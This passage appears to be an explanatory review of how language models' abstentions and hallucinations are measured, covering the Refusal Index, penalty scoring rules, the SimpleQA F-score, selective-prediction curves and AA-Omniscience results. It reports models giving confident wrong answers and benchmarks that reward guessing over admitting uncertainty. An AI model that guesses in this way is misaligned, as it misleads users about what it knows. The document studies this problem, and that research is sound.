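Of the 40 wrong answers, 25 were to questions the model had declined. If it had declined questions at random, about 16 of the wrong answers would have been to those questions.

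Pan and colleagues turn such a table into a single number, the Refusal Index, which is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The correlation depends only on how the two probabilities rank the questions. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

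Measuring those probabilities directly would require asking each question many times. Pan and colleagues instead estimate the index from the two passes, which takes an assumption about how declining and errors are related:

1. Each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its tendency to get it wrong.
2. Once both scores are put on a standard bell-curve scale, they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*.
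3. The model declines when the first score is above a cutoff, and is wrong when the second is above another cutoff.

This is a Gaussian copula, which describes how two quantities move together without assuming anything about how each one is distributed. In the example, the model declined 40% of the questions and would get 40% wrong, so both cutoffs are set to leave 40% of questions above them. The table shows that 25% of the questions are above both cutoffs, which requires a correlation of about 0.56. The conversion to Spearman's correlation is

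$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

which gives an index of about 0.54.

The researchers tested 16 models and used five datasets: SimpleQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets with misleading or inadequate background passages. The SimpleQA results show how little the index depends on accuracy:

| Model | Declined | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy | Refusal Index |
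|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Mistral-123B | 43% | 19% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 gave almost four times as many correct answers as Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude was better at declining the questions it would get wrong. Mistral and Gemini declined about equally often, but Mistral was much better at choosing which questions to decline. In a further test of five models, the index averaged 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions. It fell to 0.32 when the background passage did not contain the answer and to 0.24 when passages contradicted each other.

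Pan and colleagues tested whether the index depends on the prompt by running five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged declining to different degrees. The table compares the run with the most refusals to the run with the fewest. Each change is a percentage of the measure's average over the four prompts, so some exceed 100%.

| Measure | Average change | Range across the five models |
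|---|---|---|
| Share declined | +98% | +43% to +204% |
| Overall accuracy | −80% | −131% to −40% |
| Selective accuracy | +49% | +12% to +96% |
| Refusal Index | +7% | −19% to +42% |

On average, the index moved much less than either accuracy measure. This suggests the prompts mostly changed how often the models declined, rather than how well they chose which questions to decline. A tester who looked only at selective accuracy might have thought the models had become better at recognizing what they didn't know.

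The 7% average makes the index look steadier than it was, because increases in some models cancelled decreases in others. The average change regardless of direction was about 18%, still well below the 49% for selective accuracy. The largest change was in Gemma-3-12B, whose index is hard to estimate because it gets only about 5% of SimpleQA questions right. Its published index of 0.25 is outside its own confidence interval, which runs from −0.07 to 0.19.

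The prompts also differed in both their instructions and their examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The most cautious prompt told the model to prefer declining over risking a wrong answer, and six of its ten examples left a question unanswered. The least cautious prompt told the model to answer only if confident, and none of its examples left a question unanswered.

Pan and colleagues checked that the prompts had not changed the models' answers much. When a model answered the same question under two prompts, both answers were right or both were wrong more than 90% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence when a model is usually wrong. If a model gets 6% of its answers right, two unrelated sets of its answers would still agree in this way about 89% of the time.

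They also compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. But once the share of questions declined and the error rate are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, and the Gaussian copula can match any value of it by adjusting its correlation. A good fit to one table is therefore little evidence that the assumption is right. The stability of the index across prompts is better evidence, because a wrong assumption would tend to make the index change with the share declined.

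Repeated sampling also gives the index some support. Pan and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of declining separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the index, which needs far fewer replies. But the index ranked the models less consistently across eight test settings than overall accuracy did, with agreement scores of 0.47 and 0.87 respectively, where 1 means identical rankings. The index also needs about 25% more questions than selective accuracy to be equally precise, so a value from 100 questions, like the 0.54 in the example, would be very uncertain.

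## Scores that put a price on wrong answers

The Refusal Index measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline, but not whether it declines too many or too few. The right number depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A scoring rule can account for that harm by deducting points for errors. The size of the deduction determines the minimum chance of being correct that makes an answer worth giving.

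### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being correct, giving it earns on average

$$q - L(1-q)$$

Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 set the threshold *t* at 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and every guess is worth making. The classical correction for guessing deducts 1/(*C* − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with *C* options, which sets the threshold at 1/*C*, the chance that a blind guess is right.

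The idea is much older than language models. Kalai et al. and Terven et al. both credit Chow (1970), who worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

A test can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, then answering earns *q* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the threshold is the same. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns one rule into the other:

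| Scoring rule | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | *t* | 0 |
| The same, after subtracting *t* | 1 − *t* | 0 | −*t* |
| The same, after dividing by 1 − *t* | 1 | 0 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) = −*L* |

Deducting 3 points for an error ranks models the same way as giving 75% credit for abstaining, because a linear formula converts one score into the other. A model may still respond differently to the two wordings. In a test by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini responded to a reward for abstaining but hardly at all to a larger penalty for errors. But Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both wordings in a small check.

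Over a whole test, the average score depends on the prediction rate *p* and the selective accuracy *s*:

$$S = p\,(1+L)\,(s - t)$$

The score is positive only if selective accuracy is above the threshold *t*. If it is below, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score higher. When a new prompt adds answers, the score likewise rises only if their net marginal accuracy is above *t*. Overall accuracy is the special case where *t* is zero.

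### The penalty at which GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini

Given only the SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The table shows their scores, in points per 100 questions, under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 0.082 | 7.6% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
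| 0.33 | 25% | 9.1 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.08, which is its lead in correct answers (4.6 points) divided by its excess of wrong ones (56.0 points). It is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept about 12 more wrong answers to get one more correct one. In OpenAI's earlier run of the two models, the ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.04.

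A penalty of 1 puts both models below zero, because neither was right on half of the questions it answered.

When told always to guess, GPT-5-mini gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with its results without that instruction, however, GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so guessing improves its score only if the penalty is below about 0.10.

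### What the SimpleQA F-score rewards

The F-score that Wei and colleagues report for SimpleQA is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and selective accuracy. If a model answers *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, then

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{C}+\frac{A}{C}} = \frac{2C}{N+A}$$

Every answer adds one to the F-score's denominator, and a correct answer also adds two to its numerator. On a long test, an extra answer therefore raises the score if its probability of being correct is above half the current F-score.

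With the bare questions, GPT-5-mini has an F-score of 23.4% and o4-mini 20.9%, so GPT-5-mini ranks first by F-score but not by overall accuracy. Extra answers raise GPT-5-mini's F-score only if their net marginal accuracy is above half that score, or 11.7%, a threshold that corresponds to a penalty of only 0.13 per wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its net marginal accuracy was about 9%, just below the threshold, so its F-score fell to 22.0%.

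The threshold for answering is half the model's own F-score, regardless of the harm an error would do. A model with an F-score of 10% gains from any answer with more than a 5% chance of being correct, while one with an F-score of 90% needs more than a 45% chance. The threshold can never exceed 50%, so the F-score rewards some answers that would be reckless on a question about a drug dose. The F-score also cannot fall below zero, so it cannot show that a model did worse than one that always abstains.

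### Curves of error against prediction rate

A tester who doesn't want to choose one penalty can plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. This requires a confidence score for each answer. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, then adds each one in turn and recalculates the error rate among those included so far. Terven and colleagues cite Geifman and El-Yaniv for studying this tradeoff in neural networks that classify data.

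In this invented example, a model has an answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence matches its accuracy. Each row adds a less confident group of answers to those in the row above.

| Answers added | Correct among them | Prediction rate | Error rate among all released | Score, *L* = 0 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 90% confidence | 18 | 20% | 10% | 18 | 16 | **12** |
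| 20 at 70% | 14 | 40% | 20% | 32 | **24** | 8 |
| 20 at 40% | 8 | 60% | 33% | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 40 at 10% | 4 | 100% | 56% | **44** | −12 | −124 |

The third and fourth columns give the curve, which doesn't depend on the penalty. Readers can use it to find the best stopping point for any penalty, which is just before the first group whose accuracy falls below that penalty's threshold. With no penalty, the model should release every answer. With a penalty of 1 it should stop at 40 answers, and with a penalty of 3 at 20.

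A model whose curve is lower than another's at every prediction rate is the better choice whatever the penalty for an error. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the penalty, and the curves show at which prediction rates each model does better.

Terven and colleagues used a simple confidence filter and a trained selector to decide which trivia answers to release. When each was set to release answers with at least a 65% estimated chance of being correct, both released about 40% of the answers. The filter had an error rate of 23.0% and the selector 16.2%, so the selector did better at that release rate whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 85%, the filter released only two of 2,000 answers, both correct, while the selector released 20.9% with an error rate of 11.3%. Comparing the two results at 85% requires either a set penalty for wrong answers or the filter's error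 rates at other release rates.

Such curves are harder to draw for a chat model that returns only text, because each prompt gives a single point, and a new prompt may change the answers themselves as well as how many questions the model answers. A curve also measures what someone could achieve by filtering the answers afterwards, not how well the model decides when to abstain.

### The argument that benchmarks encourage guessing

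Kalai and colleagues use the threshold rule to explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently. Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. In a simplified setting, they prove that a base model trained on error-free text will still make up facts at a rate roughly no lower than the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can reduce these errors, and the rest of the argument tries to explain why it has not removed them:

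1. On a test with no penalty for errors, abstaining never scores better than guessing.
2. Most influential benchmarks have no such penalty.
3. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods.
4. Development therefore favors models that guess.

When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, if the question has a finite number of possible replies and at least one reply other than an abstention is correct. However little the model knows, at least one of those replies must have a chance above zero of being correct, so giving it has a positive expected score. This proof doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, which some tests of social bias include.

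Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for saying "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, where a grading model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But the model's instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

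Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure guessing either. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of zero.

Some leaderboards have since changed. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one component now explicitly credits a model for declining instead of answering wrongly, but it makes up only 5% of the index. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which counts only correct answers, makes up 10%.

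The evidence that scores shape development is more circumstantial. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the same benchmarks when they release models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) states that tests that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during later training. This evidence doesn't show how often a developer rejected a more cautious model because of its accuracy score.

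An experiment by Terven and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the effect of a reward. In an early phase of their work, they trained two versions of each of three open models on factual questions. One version earned a reward only for correct answers, and the other also lost points for errors according to a stated threshold. They tested both versions on two sets of questions, using thresholds of 60% and 80% and a score that penalized errors. The version trained on accuracy alone scored lower in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, on a scale where a correct answer and a wrong one are one point apart. An accuracy reward used in training can therefore teach a model to guess, while a leaderboard affects models less directly, through people's decisions.

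These leaderboards encourage guessing, but developers can accept a lower accuracy score if they value caution more. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the bare SimpleQA questions unanswered, although OpenAI developed it while the leaderboards were in use.

### A consistency check on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring could make a sensible safeguard look like a mistake. In February 2026, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The safeguard was a consistency check:

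1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both replies and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the program returns the first reply. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

They first gave the models only the questions. Then they added a scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, that told the models how much credit an abstention would earn. Each table entry shows the average score per question without the check, followed by an arrow and the score with it. When the penalty is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy.

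| Model | No rule stated, *L* = 0 | No rule stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

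Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, from 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. This share is the score at a penalty of 0 minus the score at a penalty of 1.

These figures also give the approximate penalty above which the check raises a model's score. GPT-5 lost 7 points of correct answers and 30 points of wrong ones, so its threshold is about 0.23. The thresholds are 0.3 for Claude, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini. For most of these models, rejecting the check makes sense only for someone who considers an error less than half as bad as a correct answer is good.

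When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated rules consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. Other changes also contributed to this result. At a penalty of 1, the check already helped when the prompt did not state the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. At a penalty of 0, the check worked differently. When the replies disagreed, the model picked the better of the two instead of abstaining. The small gains in accuracy came from this choice between two attempts, and a check that can only withhold answers could not have produced them.

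Stating the rule in the prompt also changed the models' behavior and raised their scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. A penalty that the tester applies only afterwards can't have this effect, since it isn't in the prompt when the model either answers or declines.

### Problems with choosing and stating a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions 75% credit for abstaining and still guess when someone asks a question without stating a rule. Tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use, but then the tester has to decide how heavily to penalize errors, and the model has to infer the penalty.

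No single penalty is correct for every wrong answer, because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym is usually harmless, but an error about how many people an elevator can carry may not be, and overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Anthropic reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 in which a wrong answer cancels a correct one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues consider this 50% threshold better than a threshold of zero but not right for every use.

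Moon's tests of open models showed that stating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The four frontier models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Although the prompt told them the rule, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Fewer than 75% of their answers were therefore correct at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

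Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the test itself. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of its items are faulty. If the answer key were wrong for 3% of questions and the penalty were 9, a model that answered everything correctly would score 0.70 instead of 1. Faulty items alone can't push the score of a model that answers most questions below zero, but they may exaggerate its overconfidence.

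Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, raises a different objection, that penalties look only at the answer a model gives and ignore the alternatives it considered. Suppose C is the correct option and two models assign these probabilities:

| Model | A | B | C (correct) | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
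| 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models would choose C and get full marks, but the first assigns most of its remaining probability to wrong options, while the second assigns most of it to abstaining. Burns proposes a score that subtracts the total probability of wrong answers from the probability of the correct answer, then multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model gets (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second gets (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. On this score, six open models all averaged below zero on six of 12 established benchmarks.

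The score identifies lucky choices that ordinary accuracy would miss, but training a model to maximize it would teach the model to appear certain whenever it was more than 50% sure. For example, a model that is 60% sure of one option gets its highest expected score by putting all its probability on that option. Like option scoring, the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

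The component of the Artificial Analysis index that rewards declining comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 open questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company tests models without demonstrations, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

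- **Accuracy**: the same as overall accuracy.
- **Hallucination rate**: incorrect answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- **Net score**: the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, from −100 to 100. This is a penalty of 1, with a threshold of 50%.

"Hallucination rate" here means how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the correct answer. Other authors use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives much lower figures.

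Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). It also ranks second and third on both measures at lower effort settings. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its estimated hallucination rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21). The most accurate model therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but those are only about a fifth of all questions.

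A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, and Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first on the original version of the test, with a rate of 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate is therefore useful only when read alongside accuracy or the prediction rate.

Two earlier Claude models rank differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. As shares of all questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 points more correct answers and about 1.8 points more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level at a penalty of 1. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less harm than a correct answer does good,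 and Fable 5 is better for someone who thinks it does more.

The overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. A very accurate model can therefore lose index points by answering more questions correctly, because each correct answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%) despite no new errors, which would subtract 0.14 points. The net score avoids this problem because a correct answer always raises it.

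Scores have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even frontier models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the change lowered most models' scores, so 67 is still a large improvement.

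### Training a model to follow a requested threshold

If models don't follow stated thresholds well, developers might train them to. Terven and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each prompt gave a factual question and a threshold *t*, and the model could answer briefly or reply "IDK". A correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and "IDK" earned nothing. This is the rule in the middle row of the table of equivalent rules. Training used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The main test used 65% and 85%, so the model could not just repeat what it had learned for particular numbers.

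The team used reinforcement learning, which makes replies with higher rewards more likely. To test whether the model learned to use the threshold, they trained a control version on the same prompts but always calculated its reward with a threshold of 75%. The table shows results on 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over the two test thresholds and, for the trained versions, over three training runs. A model that always abstained would score zero.

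| Method | Prediction rate | Error rate among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Trained with the requested threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Trained with a fixed threshold | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Untrained model's answers, confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Untrained model's answers, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

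Training made the model much more cautious, but there is little evidence that it learned to follow the threshold. When the requested threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the version trained with varying thresholds. It fell by 2.2 points in the control version, even though that version's reward had never depended on the requested threshold. Training with varying thresholds gave a higher average score, but not in all three runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

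Part of the difficulty comes from how this kind of training compares replies. For each question, the model produced several replies, and the training program compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the others. At a threshold of 65%, a correct answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The difference between right and wrong is one point in both cases, so if every reply is an answer, changing the threshold doesn't change the comparison. The model can learn what the threshold means only from questions on which some replies answer and others abstain.

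Leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers worked better. The confidence filter prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true, converts the probability of "True" into an estimated chance of being correct, and releases the answer if that estimate is above the threshold. The selector does the same after training on 8,000 graded answers, and it outperformed the filter in all three runs. Both start from the unchanged model's answers, which suggests that the model had more information about its reliability than it used when choosing whether to answer.

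The improvement did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The selector still beat the filter there, but its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining. Its estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct were based on trivia questions and were too high for NQ-Open. At a threshold of 85%, a third of the answers it released were marked wrong.

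Some of those answers may have been right, because the scoring program accepted only exact matches with listed answers. A person with help from ChatGPT reviewed 150 replies from the two tests. The program had marked 62 of them wrong, and the reviewer judged 40 of those 62 correct. The team chose the replies to cover different kinds of cases, so this sample does not give the overall rate of grading mistakes. With the reviewed grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than declining to answer.
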